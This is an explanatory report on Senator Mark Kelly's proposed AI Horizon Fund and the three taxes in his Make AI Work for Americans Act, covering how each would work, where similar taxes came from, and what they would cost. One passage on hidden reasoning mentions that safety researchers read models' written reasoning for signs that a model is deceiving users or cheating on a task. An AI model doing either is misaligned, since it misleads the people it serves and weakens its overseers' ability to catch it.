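# The AI Horizon Fund in Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act

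## What is the AI Horizon Fund, and where does the proposal come from?

The AI Horizon Fund is a proposed federal trust fund that would help American workers, jobseekers and communities cope with the effects of artificial intelligence. It is the centerpiece of the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced on September 24, 2026, and which has not become law. The bill would create three new taxes on large technology companies: one on revenue from digital advertising, one on AI use, and one on AI firms' profits above a normal level. The revenue would go into the fund, which would pay for job programs, small-business support and higher unemployment benefits. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), the Treasury would start the fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay over time. A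 council of AI experts, including people from labor, higher education and workforce development, would oversee the fund.

### The AI for America roadmap

Kelly first proposed the fund on September 17, 2025, a year before the bill, in a policy roadmap called AI for America, which also covered the future of workers, infrastructure and public trust in AI. In the press release for the roadmap, *Kelly Releases AI for America, a Roadmap to Make AI Work*, his office wrote that the country could see 12 million job transitions by 2030, and that by some estimates data centers could then account for up to 12 percent of national electricity demand. The fund was meant to address both problems, so money from AI companies could have gone to apprenticeships or to substations.

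In the roadmap, Senator Mark Kelly argued for the fund largely by appealing to AI companies' own interests. He wrote that they have "a duty to partner with the public sector" and to put some of their gains into skills, energy and clean water. If they refuse, "they threaten the foundations of their own success" and may lose public support. He made the same argument at an Axios event that month. In the excerpts his office released, *Kelly Discusses his New AI for America Roadmap in Live Conversation*, he calls the fund a partnership between the public and the companies that benefit from AI, and argues that taxpayers alone cannot cover the cost of the infrastructure.

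Kelly left open how the companies would pay. He called the payments "contributions", and the roadmap suggested several fees or taxes that could fund them, including charges on "large-scale use of public resources, like power, water, and land", on profits from AI-powered advertising tools, or on "AI-based revenue windfalls". The Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank, noted that the plan did not specify a tax mechanism. News clippings in Kelly's *Kelly Releases AI for America, a Roadmap for Lasting Leadership* describe the plan differently. Axios said it would require companies to contribute, the Arizona Republic described a new tax on AI company revenues, and Sherwood News said the top AI firms would join together to contribute.

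Under the roadmap, the fund would sit outside Congress's normal appropriations process, the yearly votes in which lawmakers decide how much most federal programs may spend.

In the same clippings, Puck's reporter pointed out that Kelly wanted to draw on the "enormous profits" of AI companies when few large technology firms, apart from chipmakers such as Nvidia, were making any profit from AI. This early objection still matters for the bill. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who studies automation, called the roadmap "a good starting point". Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* noted that earlier Democratic bills had emphasized regulating how companies develop and deploy AI models, whereas Kelly wanted to tax the companies and spend the proceeds on workers and infrastructure.

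In March 2026, Kelly was still presenting the fund as a way to pay for the electricity grid. *Kelly Outlines His Vision For AI Regulation* (Urbach, 2026) reports that he spoke about it at length that month at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He described it as a pool of money from data center companies for electrical upgrades, so that homeowners' bills would not rise. Kelly had also criticized President Trump's Rate Payer Protection Pledge, under which major technology companies promised to supply their own power for data centers, calling it a "handshake deal". His doubts about voluntary promises probably led him toward compulsory payments.

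Kelly also described his jobs figure differently at Brookings. He said that there were estimates of "12 million unemployed people" by 2030 or a couple of years later. His 2025 release had given 12 million as the number of job *transitions*, as demand for labor grows in some fields and shrinks in others. A person who leaves a shrinking occupation for a growing one has made a transition, perhaps without a day out of work. The fund would pay for both retraining and unemployment benefits, so its costs would be very different depending on which meaning is used.

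### The floor speech and the bill

Kelly announced the bill in a Senate floor speech on September 22, 2026. Drawing on his time as a Space Shuttle pilot, he compared the state of AI to a cockpit with the master alarm flashing. He attacked President Trump for calling Americans' fears a hoax and House Speaker Mike Johnson for putting the matter off until after a seven-week recess. Turning to the fund, he said AI companies were getting rich from a technology trained on "the wealth of humanity's research, knowledge, and work", and that his bill would make them "give some of that wealth back to us". Blog for Arizona's *In a Senate Floor Speech* (2026) quotes the speech at length.

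Kelly's tone had hardened since the 2025 roadmap, which described the companies as partners with an interest in looking after a shared resource. In the speech, he argued that they owed a debt because they had built their products from something everyone had helped make, and he told the Senate not to expect help from corporations "out of the goodness of their hearts".

Kelly introduced the bill two days later. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes its aim as making the companies that benefit most from AI "pay their fair share" and invest in American workers. Some of his supporters also cited the harm AI could cause. Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, said that the companies bringing in AI "should pay to fix the societal harms it will cause", and the Reverend Al Sharpton spoke of an obligation to displaced workers. Both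 statements appear in Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), alongside endorsements from the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers.

These reasons support different taxes. If AI companies should pay because they strain the grid, the natural tax is on electricity. If they owe a debt for humanity's accumulated knowledge, that suggests taking a share of their profits. If the concern is lost jobs, the most direct tax would be on employers who replace workers with AI, but none of the bill's three taxes does that.

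The bill's taxes come only partly from the roadmap. Kelly's options in 2025 included a charge on profits from AI-powered advertising and one on "revenue windfalls". The bill would tax revenue from that advertising and "excess profits". The charge on power, water and land is missing from Roll Call's list of the bill's taxes, which instead includes a tax on AI use based on the data generated.

The bill's spending is also narrower than the 2025 roadmap's. Roll Call reports that the bill would fund paid service jobs that lead to careers, support entrepreneurs and small businesses, and raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of a worker's former wage for 26 weeks. It describes clean energy and the grid as parts of Kelly's broader AI plan. The bill's statement of purpose is broader, promising to "expand economic security, quality jobs, and community benefits", so some local projects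 might still qualify. The day before the bill's introduction, O'Sullivan (2026) wrote in *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation*, a story for the Phoenix broadcaster KTAR, that companies would also pay toward power and water infrastructure, which fits the roadmap better than the bill.

### Where the bill stands

Kelly introduced the bill without cosponsors. Roll Call's report on the introduction gives no bill number and names no committee. Because the bill is built on three taxes, it is likely to go to the Committee on Finance, which has jurisdiction over revenue measures under Senate rules.

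On October 13, 2026, the Targeted News Service reported that the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, had analyzed the legislation. The service summarizes bills whatever their chances of passing, so the analysis is not a step toward passage. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and Kelly would have to introduce it again.

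This bill is easy to confuse with another that Kelly introduced in the same year, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026), or AI DATA Act (S. 4742). Kelly introduced that bill on June 10 with two Indiana Republicans, Jim Banks and Todd Young, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. According to Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI's Impact*, the AI DATA Act also builds on the AI for America roadmap, but it deals with federal labor statistics.

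### Tax and budget terms

A *federal trust fund* is an account to which the law assigns certain revenue for a certain purpose. The Highway Trust Fund, for example, uses federal fuel taxes to pay for roads and transit. In private law, a trustee must follow the terms of the trust, but Congress writes the terms of a federal trust fund and can rewrite them. The assigned revenue can also fall short. Fuel taxes have for years brought in less than the highway program spends, and Congress has made up the difference from general revenue. Kelly's bill would start the fund with a $30 billion *seed appropriation*, an advance that would let it begin spending before the taxes bring in much money. The fund would have to repay the Treasury with some of the later tax revenue.

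The *tax base* is what a tax applies to, and the amount due is the rate multiplied by the base. For a local property tax, the base is the assessed value of the house. The choice of base largely determines who pays. A company that takes in $10 billion in a year and spends $12 billion would owe nothing under a tax on profit, but $300 million under a 3 percent tax on revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are likewise currently unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax (Ramzanali 2026, *34 Ways to Tax AI*). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia earn large profits from selling the infrastructure behind AI and the products that distribute it. Kelly's three taxes have different bases (revenue, data and profit), so each would reach a different mix of these companies.

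Economists also use "tax base" to mean everything a government taxes. About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor, mostly payroll and income taxes. If AI shifts income from wages to the owners of capital, whom current law taxes more lightly, federal revenue could fall even while the economy grows. Ramzanali treats this as a real risk of uncertain size. That risk gives people a reason to tax AI besides helping displaced workers.

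An *excise tax* is a tax on a particular good, service or activity, such as the federal gasoline tax, which charges a fixed number of cents per gallon. Legislators have repeatedly turned to excise taxes in the AI debate. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) mentions one on the energy that data centers use, and Senator Bernie Sanders's rival bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would impose one on "systemically important AI activity". Kelly's AI usage tax is similar to the gasoline tax, but it applies to units of data instead of gallons.

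A *token* is a small chunk of text or other data that an AI model reads or writes. In English, a token averages about four characters, so a short word is usually one token and a long word may be several. AI companies commonly charge business customers by the token, which makes tokens an obvious thing to tax. But Kelly's bill uses a different unit, 10 kilobytes of binary data, according to Leahey (2026), who writes on tax policy.

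*Incidence* means who bears the cost of a tax once prices, wages and profits have adjusted, which may not be the company that sends the payment to the Treasury. If a tax of 10 cents a gallon raises the price at the pump by 8 cents, drivers bear four-fifths of it, even though the fuel company pays it to the Treasury. The same problem arises with AI on a larger scale, because other businesses use it to make their own goods and services. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* warns that the cost of a token tax could spread across the economy in this way. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, praised Kelly's bill because the industry would pay for it, "so the cost doesn't fall on workers alone". Whether he is right depends on incidence, which may differ for each of the three taxes.

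## How would the tax on digital advertising work?

The digital advertising tax would charge the largest technology companies on their revenue from online ads. Press accounts give few details. Roll Call describes the base as "digital advertising revenues", without limiting it to ads that AI creates or places, but gives no rate, size threshold, definition of a digital ad or rule for deciding which revenue counts as American. The bill itself may well settle these points, since Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, praised its "admirably detailed revenue proposals" in an endorsement that Senator Mark Kelly released.

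The missing terms would determine which companies owe the tax and how much. Google, for example, sells ads that appear on other companies' websites and passes most of what the advertiser paid to the owners of those sites. A tax on gross revenue would count the whole payment, while a tax on net revenue would count only Google's share. The threshold could depend on worldwide revenue or on American revenue alone. The rule for location would matter if, say, a German carmaker paid a California company to show ads to drivers in Texas. The payment would be US revenue if the law went by the viewer's location, but German revenue if it went by the advertiser's address.

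### H.R. 6335 and a worked example

A House bill offers a more detailed example of what such a federal tax could look like. Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 6335, the Education Not Endless Scrolling Act, in December 2025. It would impose a 50 percent excise tax on digital advertising revenue above $2.5 billion. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the bill defines digital advertising broadly, to include banner ads, search ads, sponsored shopping results and full-screen ads shown between pages. The tax would therefore cover Amazon's sponsored listings, Google's search ads and Meta's ads on Instagram.

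According to another tracker's summary, PRIA's *Education Not Endless Scrolling Act*, a company would owe the tax if it had at least $2.5 billion in US ad receipts the previous year. The Treasury could also penalize platforms that promote virtual private networks, which make a user appear to connect from somewhere else, as a way to evade the tax. That penalty makes sense only if the tax depends on where the viewer is, so the bill probably counts ad revenue as US revenue when the viewer is in the United States.

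Under H.R. 6335, a company with $20 billion in US digital ad revenue both this year and last would owe no tax on the first $2.5 billion and 50 percent on the remaining $17.5 billion. Its tax would be $8.75 billion, or almost 44 percent of its ad revenue.

Kelly's tax would equal the rate multiplied by whatever revenue the bill does not exempt. With no exemption, each percentage point would cost this company $200 million. It would owe $600 million at 3 percent, the rate France chose for its digital services tax in 2019, and $2 billion at 10 percent, the top rate in Maryland. Exempting the first $2.5 billion, as H.R. 6335 does, would lower those amounts to $525 million and $1.75 billion. These rates are illustrations, and Kelly's could be higher or lower.

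The rate also affects how platforms do business. At 50 percent, a platform above the threshold keeps 50 cents of each additional dollar an advertiser pays. If earning that dollar costs the platform 60 cents, perhaps because it shares revenue with a video's creator, it loses 10 cents on the sale. The platform would do better to show fewer ads or to charge for subscriptions, which the tax would not cover.

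Congressman Jake Auchincloss would probably welcome that. His office's *Congressman Auchincloss introduces the Education Not Endless Scrolling Act* (2025) blames large technology companies for an "information crisis" and for spreading "click-bait and slop". His bill, H.R. 6335, would divide the proceeds equally among local journalism, tutoring in schools that serve poor children, and career and technical education. Only the last overlaps much with Kelly's fund. The bill went to the House Ways and Means Committee and the House Education and Workforce Committee on the day it was introduced.

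### Why tax revenue instead of profit?

A tax on revenue is charged without deducting costs, so it takes the largest share of profit from companies with thin margins. For example, a search company that shows ads on its own pages and an ad network that buys space from other websites and resells it might each take in $10 billion from US advertisers. The search company might keep 40 percent of that as profit, and the network 5 percent.

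| | Search company | Ad network |
|---|---|---|
| US ad revenue | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Profit before tax | $4 billion | $500 million |
| 5 percent tax on revenue | $500 million | $500 million |
| Share of profit the revenue tax takes | 12.5 percent | 100 percent |
| 21 percent tax on profit, for comparison | $840 million | $105 million |

The same $500 million would be a moderate cost for one company but would eliminate the other's profit. A high threshold would protect small sellers, but it would not help a large company with thin margins. Counting only net revenue would help the ad network a good deal, since it passes most of what it takes in to the websites.

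The case for taxing revenue anyway is that companies can reduce their taxable profits much more easily than their sales. Ramzanali cites figures from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group that favors higher corporate taxes. The figures put Alphabet's effective federal income tax rate at 7.9 percent, Meta's at 3.6 percent and Amazon's at 1.4 percent, compared with a statutory rate of 21 percent. The three companies together received $49.5 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. One reason for the low rates is bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the cost of new equipment at once instead of over several years. A company that spends heavily on data centers can therefore report little taxable profit even when its ad business earns a lot, but it would still owe a tax on ad revenue.

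Roll Call writes that Kelly's bill would depend on AI firms "seeing high profits, including from digital advertising". That description fits the excess profits tax better than the advertising tax, which companies would owe even in years when they lost money. The advertising tax would therefore give the fund steadier revenue than the excess profits tax, but it would be harder on struggling companies.

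### Maryland's tax and its court cases

Maryland enacted the first American tax aimed at digital advertising in February 2021, when legislators overrode the governor's veto. The rate rises with a company's worldwide revenue, from 2.5 percent for companies above $100 million to 10 percent for those above $15 billion. The state applies that rate only to revenue from ads in Maryland, which it estimates from the share of devices receiving the ads that are in the state. The legislature exempted broadcasters and news organizations.

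The US Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups sued in federal court, but federal law keeps most challenges to state taxes out of federal courts, and the judges declined to rule on the tax itself. Subsidiaries of Comcast and Verizon sued in state court, where a trial judge held in October 2022 that the tax violated the Constitution and the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law that bars states from singling out electronic commerce for taxation. Maryland's Supreme Court threw out that decision in May 2023 because the companies had skipped the state's administrative appeals, without deciding whether the tax was lawful. Companies then pursued refunds through the Maryland Tax Court.

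The trade groups did win on one point. Maryland had forbidden companies to pass the tax on to customers through a separate fee or a line on the invoice, though they could still raise their prices as long as they did not label the increase as a tax. In August 2025, a federal appeals court struck down this ban as a violation of free speech.

Most of these problems apply only to state taxes. The Internet Tax Freedom Act and the constitutional limits on taxing interstate commerce restrict state and local governments, but would not stop Congress from imposing its own tax. If Congress tried to keep the cost off advertisers' invoices, as Maryland did, it would face the same free speech objection.

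Other states are interested, partly because Maryland has collected money while the cases continue. Pennsylvania House Democrats proposed extending to digital ads a 5 percent gross receipts tax that telecommunications companies already pay. One sponsor pointed to the more than $170 million that Maryland had raised, according to Pennsylvania House Democrats. Another promised that the bill "doesn't cost people in Pennsylvania a penny", though Europe's experience makes that doubtful.

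### Who paid Europe's digital services taxes?

A digital services tax applies to a large company's revenue from certain online businesses, usually including advertising. France introduced a 3 percent tax in 2019 on advertising, online marketplaces and sales of user data. The United Kingdom followed in 2020 with a 2 percent tax on search engines, social media and online marketplaces. Austria's tax, also from 2020, is the closest to Kelly's because it covers only digital advertising. The rate is 5 percent, and it applies to companies with at least €750 million in worldwide revenue and €25 million in Austrian digital ad revenue.

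Google responded by adding fees to advertisers' bills. From November 2020, it charged an extra 5 percent on ads shown in Austria and 2 percent on ads shown in the United Kingdom, matching each country's tax rate. In 2021, it added 2 percent in France, where the tax was 3 percent. Amazon raised the fees it charged British sellers on its marketplace by 2 percent.

The invoices suggest nearly complete pass-through, but advertisers may bear less of the tax than that because Google sells most of its ads by auction. An advertiser who will pay at most $1.00 for a click can respond to a 5 percent fee by bidding about 95 cents. The total is still about $1.00, so Google in effect absorbs the tax. Advertisers who watch their costs closely will bid less, while a small shop that doesn't change its bids will pay the full fee. To measure the real split, economists would need to compare the change in the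 total price per click after the tax with the change over the same period in countries that had no such tax.

In a widely quoted 2019 forecast, made before the French tax took effect, the consulting firm Deloitte expected consumers to bear about 55 percent of the cost, businesses that use the platforms 40 percent, and the large technology companies only 5 percent. This is weak evidence for such a lopsided split, because it was only a forecast and a technology industry association commissioned it. The fees are better evidence, because they show what Google and Amazon actually did. Based on the fees, advertisers and sellers likely bore a good part of the cost, though probably not all of it.

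A low rate is much easier to pass on than a high one. A platform must charge about $1.05 to keep $1.00 after a 5 percent tax on everything it charges. With a 50 percent tax, it must charge $2.00, and many advertisers would leave before paying that. Europe's experience is therefore a reasonable guide to Kelly's tax if his rate is in single digits, but a poor guide to H.R. 6335.

### The US government's objections

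The US government has opposed these taxes under presidents of both parties. In December 2019, the US Trade Representative, who handles trade disputes for the president, concluded that France's tax discriminated against American companies. The tax applied to Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple, while its thresholds exempted most French firms. The office also objected that France was taxing revenue instead of income, contrary to the usual principles of international taxation. It reached similar conclusions about the Austrian and British taxes in January 2021. The Biden administration announced tariffs in response that June but suspended them immediately to leave time for negotiations. President Trump revived the threat in 2025, and Canada agreed that June to drop its tax after he broke off trade talks over it.

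Kelly's tax would make this position awkward. The discrimination complaint would not apply, since the United States would be taxing its own companies and could tax large foreign ones on the same terms. But the complaint about taxing revenue would apply in full. If Congress passed the bill, France could reasonably ask why the United States called the French tax on ad revenue a trade barrier while adopting one of its own.

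### Why tax advertising to pay for AI's effects on jobs?

The most practical reason to tax digital advertising is that the advertising companies, unlike the leading AI developers, have the money. Alphabet and Meta, which are among the biggest spenders on AI, earn most of their revenue from ads. AI helps them earn it by predicting which ads people will click and by writing and illustrating ads. Copywriters, designers and media buyers used to do some of that work. OpenAI also began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, so a tax on digital advertising could eventually apply to chatbots too. Ramzanali lists digital services taxes and surveillance advertising taxes among the ways to tax AI companies and their products.

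Even so, ad revenue is a poor measure of the harm AI does to workers. A company that sells software to replace call-center staff would owe nothing under this tax if it sold no ads, while Meta would owe the tax on a banner ad even if AI had never displaced a worker. Sperling described the bill's taxes as a way to make "those profiting from AI-induced displacement of workers" help pay for it, but this tax would reach those companies only if they also sold ads. In a Bloomberg Tax column, Leahey made the broader criticism that the bill struggles to link technology with economic harms. The Tax Policy Center likewise complains that lawmakers jumped to the question of "which tax?" before deciding what they were trying to do.

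The better arguments for taxing digital ads have little to do with jobs. Brookings traces the idea to Paul Romer, a Nobel laureate in economics, who proposed a progressive tax on digital ad revenue in 2019. Romer wanted to push platforms away from targeted ads, and the pursuit of users' attention that goes with them, toward models such as ad-free subscriptions. If the tax worked as he intended, its revenue would shrink, which would be a problem for a fund committed to paying unemployment benefits and repaying a $30 billion advance.

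The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy's *Taxing Advertising Would Modernize State Sales Tax Bases for the Information Age* argues that taxing advertising would be fairer to other industries. States have long exempted advertising from sales tax, which may once have helped local newspapers and television stations. The institute argues that the exemption now mostly benefits Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and other very large companies. This argument does not depend on AI, and it is a good reason to tax advertising in general, including billboards and television.

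Kelly's supporters could reply that a tax need not match its purpose closely. Congress raised tobacco taxes in 2009 to pay for children's health insurance, though most of the children had no connection to smoking. That is a fair answer, but supporters who give it can no longer claim that the companies are paying for damage they caused. They would then have to show why the advertising tax is better than other ways of raising the same money, such as a higher corporate income tax, which would not penalize low margins. The advertising tax could also burden some of the people the fund is meant to help. Kelly wants the fund to support small businesses and entrepreneurs, but small businesses buy a great many online ads, and platforms may add the tax to advertisers' bills, as Google did in Europe.

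## How would the tax on AI usage work?

The AI usage tax would charge the largest technology companies according to how much data their AI systems produce. Roll Call describes it as a tax "based on generated data". Leahey says the bill's 10-kilobyte unit is meant to measure "computational processing". Press accounts do not give the rate, the exemptions or the size at which a company would start to owe the tax.

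One English letter takes up one byte of storage, and a kilobyte is a thousand bytes. A company would calculate its tax by dividing the bytes its AI generated by 10,000 to get the number of units, then multiplying by the rate per unit. At a tenth of a cent per unit, a company whose models generated 50 trillion bytes in a year, or 5 billion units, would owe $5 million. This rate is illustrative, and the examples below all use it so they can be compared.

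Deciding which company should pay for the bytes is harder. A software company might buy the output of Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud service and resell it inside a coding tool. The same code then passes through three companies, and the law would have to choose one to pay or tax the code three times. Free chatbots raise another difficulty, because each answer to a nonpaying user would increase the company's tax but not its sales. When Google's engineers write software with Google's own models, nobody sells anything, though this is plainly AI usage and may well reduce hiring.

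### What 10 kilobytes measures

English text has about four bytes per token, so 10 kilobytes is roughly 2,500 tokens, or 1,800 words. The table applies the tax to four jobs, counting only the output the customer receives. The prices are round numbers for illustration, with text at $10 per million tokens. The agent (an AI system that works through a task in many steps) generates a million tokens of intermediate work before it answers.

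| Output | Size | Units | Tax | Assumed price | Tax as share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report of 18,000 words | 100 kilobytes | 10 | 1 cent | 25 cents | 4 percent |
| Image | 2 megabytes | 200 | 20 cents | 5 cents | 400 percent |
| One-minute video | 100 megabytes | 10,000 | $10 | $10 | 100 percent |
| One word from an agent after three hours | 3 bytes | 0.0003 | Almost nothing | $10 | Almost zero |

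The tax on the image would be 20 times the tax on the report, even though the report might replace a week of an analyst's work and the image might be used on a birthday invitation. Generating them probably takes broadly similar amounts of computing, though this depends a lot on the models.

Generating a minute of video takes a great deal of computing, quite possibly more than the agent uses in three hours, so a high tax on the video would be reasonable if the aim is to tax computing. The unit fails more clearly for the agent, which would owe essentially nothing even though it generates 40 times as many tokens as the report and its work sells for 40 times the price.

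That matters because much of the office work that AI could take over ends in a very short answer. Suppose an insurer uses a large company's model to decide a million claims, and each decision comes back as the single word "approve" or "reject". The answers add up to about 7 megabytes, or 700 units, so the tax would be 70 cents. That is less than the tax on four images, and it would be the same even if the insurer had closed its claims department.

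The tax owed also depends on rounding. If the law counted every answer as at least one full unit, the tax on the million decisions would be $1,000, about 1,400 times as much.

### Leahey's criticism

Leahey counts the unit among the bill's "odd choices" because it defines an amount of processing by an amount of data. Bytes measure how much space a result takes up, not how much work a computer does to produce it. A model can do a lot of processing to produce a short answer, while a simple program can fill a disk with random numbers and do hardly any.

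The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, has written one that would stop states from singling out AI for taxation. *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act* defines computing power as a system's capacity to process data or carry out computational tasks, judged by factors such as processing speed, memory, data throughput and energy consumption. This definition shows what a measure of computing would normally include, and it does not list the size of the finished file. The closest factor is throughput, which measures how fast data moves through a system.

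Even for plain text, the number of bytes is only a rough measure of how much computing was done. A language model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each token it generates, so generating twice as much text with the same model takes roughly twice the computing. But a large model can easily do 100 times as much arithmetic per token as a small one that runs on a phone, and the tax on the same paragraph would be the same for both.

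Bytes are a poor measure of computing, but Leahey's wider complaint was that the tax is not tied to economic harm. A better measure of computing would not fix this, because the amount of computing a system uses is a poor guide to how many workers it displaces. A laboratory that searches for new drugs may use enormous amounts of computing without displacing anyone, while a customer service bot that uses little computing per call may replace a whole team.

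Taxing bytes rather than tokens would make the tax more consistent across models and harder to avoid. Each developer divides text into tokens in its own way, so the same page may be 700 tokens for one model and 900 for another, and a company could reduce a token tax by using longer tokens. Longer tokens would not change the number of bytes on the page. Bytes are less consistent across languages, though. In the standard encoding for text, a Hindi letter takes three bytes and an English letter takes one, so the tax on an answer in Hindi would usually be higher than the tax on the same content in English.

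### Hidden reasoning and input data

Many AI models write out long reasoning before they answer. Developers commonly charge business customers the same rate for this text as for the answer, but show them only a summary of it or nothing at all. Whether the reasoning would count toward Kelly's tax depends on what "generated data" means. The ordinary meaning would include it, because the model generates it. If the bill instead taxes only what the user receives, the reasoning would be exempt.

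The tax on the agent in the table depends almost entirely on whether hidden reasoning counts. Its million tokens of working come to about 4 megabytes, or 400 units. The tax on them would be 40 cents, or 4 percent of the price, the same share as for the written report. Counting hidden reasoning would correct the worst result in the table, but it would also raise the tax on the insurer's decisions if the model reasoned about each claim.

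Taxing a model's written reasoning could have a side effect, because it would give developers one more reason to replace that reasoning with internal numbers. Researchers at Meta showed in 2024 that a language model can do some of its reasoning this way. Safety researchers would regret the change, because they read the written reasoning for signs that a model is deceiving its users or cheating on a task. At 4 percent the incentive is probably too small to matter much, but at a high rate it might matter.

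It is even less clear whether input data counts. Roll Call's phrase suggests that only output does, but "computational processing" could also cover the data given to a model. Suppose a law firm uploads a 100-megabyte archive of scanned contracts and asks for a one-page summary. The request adds 10,000 units and $10 of tax if input counts, but less than one unit if only output does. Converting the scans to plain text first might shrink them to 1 megabyte, which would cut the tax on the input to 10 cents.

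The law would also have to exclude the data that moves inside a model. OpenAI's GPT-3, an older model whose design is public, passes 12,288 numbers through each of its 96 layers for every token. At two bytes per number, that is more than 2 megabytes per token, or over 200 taxable units. Kelly surely does not mean to tax this data, but it is binary and is closer to "computational processing" than the finished text is.

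### Can the government count the units?

The main argument that the tax is practical is that AI companies already measure usage. According to an op-ed in The American Prospect, which Representative Greg Casar of Texas posted on his House website, the companies track usage in tokens, and this is "how they know what to charge their largest customers". The government could use the same records to collect the tax.

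That answer works well for models that companies sell by the token, but it is less convincing for AI inside other products. Google writes AI summaries above its search results, Meta uses AI to choose ads, and email services use it to filter spam, all without billing anyone by the token. The companies could count the bytes, but the law would first have to define which of these systems are AI and what part of their output is taxable. A spam filter, for example, might generate a single number per message. If a model wrote a short program that then printed 100 megabytes of charts, the company could reasonably argue that the AI generated only the program.

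Technical definitions in tax law can also become outdated. In 1965 Congress defined taxable long-distance calls partly as those whose price varied with both distance and time. Phone companies later stopped charging by distance, and business customers sued for refunds, arguing that the definition no longer covered their calls. Several federal appeals courts agreed, and in 2006 the Treasury stopped collecting the tax on long-distance service and offered refunds. A definition of AI output written in 2026 could become outdated much faster. Congress could reduce this problem by letting the Treasury update the unit by regulation, but companies would then lobby and sue over each update.

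Auditing is probably the smaller problem. The tax would apply only to the largest companies, so the Internal Revenue Service would check perhaps a few dozen sets of records. The agency would need engineers who understand server logs, and a rule requiring companies to keep daily totals without keeping users' private conversations.

A tax based on bytes, unlike one based on other units, would give companies a strong incentive to compress their output before it is counted. A company can save the same picture as a 2-megabyte file or, with a slight loss of quality that few people would notice, as a 200-kilobyte file, on which it would owe a tenth of the tax. Ordinary compression also shrinks English text to perhaps a third of its size, and the user's computer can restore it exactly.

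Kelly could reply that the law should count data before compression, which would work for text but be ruinous for video, because video files are small only when compressed. A minute of high-definition video at 24 frames per second is about 9 gigabytes uncompressed, or 900,000 units. The tax on a video that sells for $10 would jump from $10 to about $900. Congress could avoid this by setting separate rates for text, images, sound and video, but the tax would then lose the simplicity that makes counting bytes attractive.

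### A fixed charge when prices are falling

A fixed tax per unit becomes a larger share of the price as AI gets cheaper. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $60 per million tokens of output. In July 2024 it released GPT-4o mini, which people preferred to the original GPT-4 in public blind comparisons, and charged 60 cents for the same number of tokens. A million tokens is about 400 of Kelly's units, so the illustrative tax would be 40 cents for either model. That would have been less than 1 percent of GPT-4's price and 67 percent of GPT-4o mini's.

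The federal gasoline tax has the opposite problem, because it has stayed at 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993 and has lost much of its value to inflation. With AI, a rate that looks trivial when Congress passes the law could become a heavy tax within a few years. It would also be heaviest on the cheapest models, which students and small businesses are more likely to use.

Congress could have the Treasury reset the rate each year to a given percentage of the average price. This is workable, but Congress could simply tax the price instead. According to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*, Casar's bill would tax tokens, which it defines as discrete units of data, at a rate that depends on the unemployment rate. That would link the tax to the job market, but its burden would still grow as prices fall.

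A rate that sounds small can also be a large tax, depending on the unit it applies to. Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California in 2026, proposed charging a "fraction of a cent" for AI use without giving an exact figure, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. A tenth of a cent comes to 40 cents per million tokens if charged on every 10 kilobytes, but $1,000 per million tokens if charged on every token, which is 100 times the assumed price of the text itself.

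### Foreign and self-hosted models

Because the tax would apply only to the largest technology companies, customers could avoid it by buying from a smaller American developer, or from a foreign company if the law does not reach it. They could also download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the files needed to run it. If they ran it on their own computers, nobody would bill them for using it, and no large company would have any bytes to report.

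Congress could close some of these routes. It could tax large foreign companies on what they sell to American users, as European governments do when they require foreign sellers to collect value-added tax on digital services. It could also collect from cloud companies that rent out computers for running AI. Ramzanali lists a cloud computing tax, paid by data center operators and cloud providers, as a separate option. But a cloud company often can't tell what a customer's software is doing, and would have to charge by computing time instead of bytes.

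The tax would still not reach a company that runs an open model on its own machines. This requires expensive chips and people who can maintain them, so few businesses would do it to avoid a 4 percent tax. Many would do it to avoid a 67 percent tax, especially the biggest users, who are also the employers most able to automate jobs on a large scale.

### Taxing a business input

Economists have a more basic objection, which would apply even if the government could count every byte. Businesses buy AI mostly to produce something else. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what people finally consume and not the inputs used to produce it, because a tax on inputs pushes businesses toward more expensive ways of working. If AI can do a job for $10 and a person can do it for $10.30, a 4 percent tax raises the AI's cost to $10.40. The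 employer then chooses the person, and the job uses 30 cents more of the economy's resources than necessary.

The cost can also build up along a supply chain. Suppose an accounting firm pays the tax on the AI it uses and raises its fees to a parts maker. The parts maker, which also pays the tax on its own AI, then raises its prices to a carmaker. The effect would be slight at low rates. If AI makes up 2 percent of a firm's costs, a 4 percent tax on AI raises the firm's total costs by 0.08 percent.

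The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, opposes even a tax on computing power, which would fit the phrase "computational processing" better than a tax on bytes would. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) traces the idea to Bill Gates's 2017 proposal to tax robots, which was based on the fear that robots would displace workers and shrink the tax base. ITIF argues that people who now apply this reasoning to AI overlook the tax's economic consequences.

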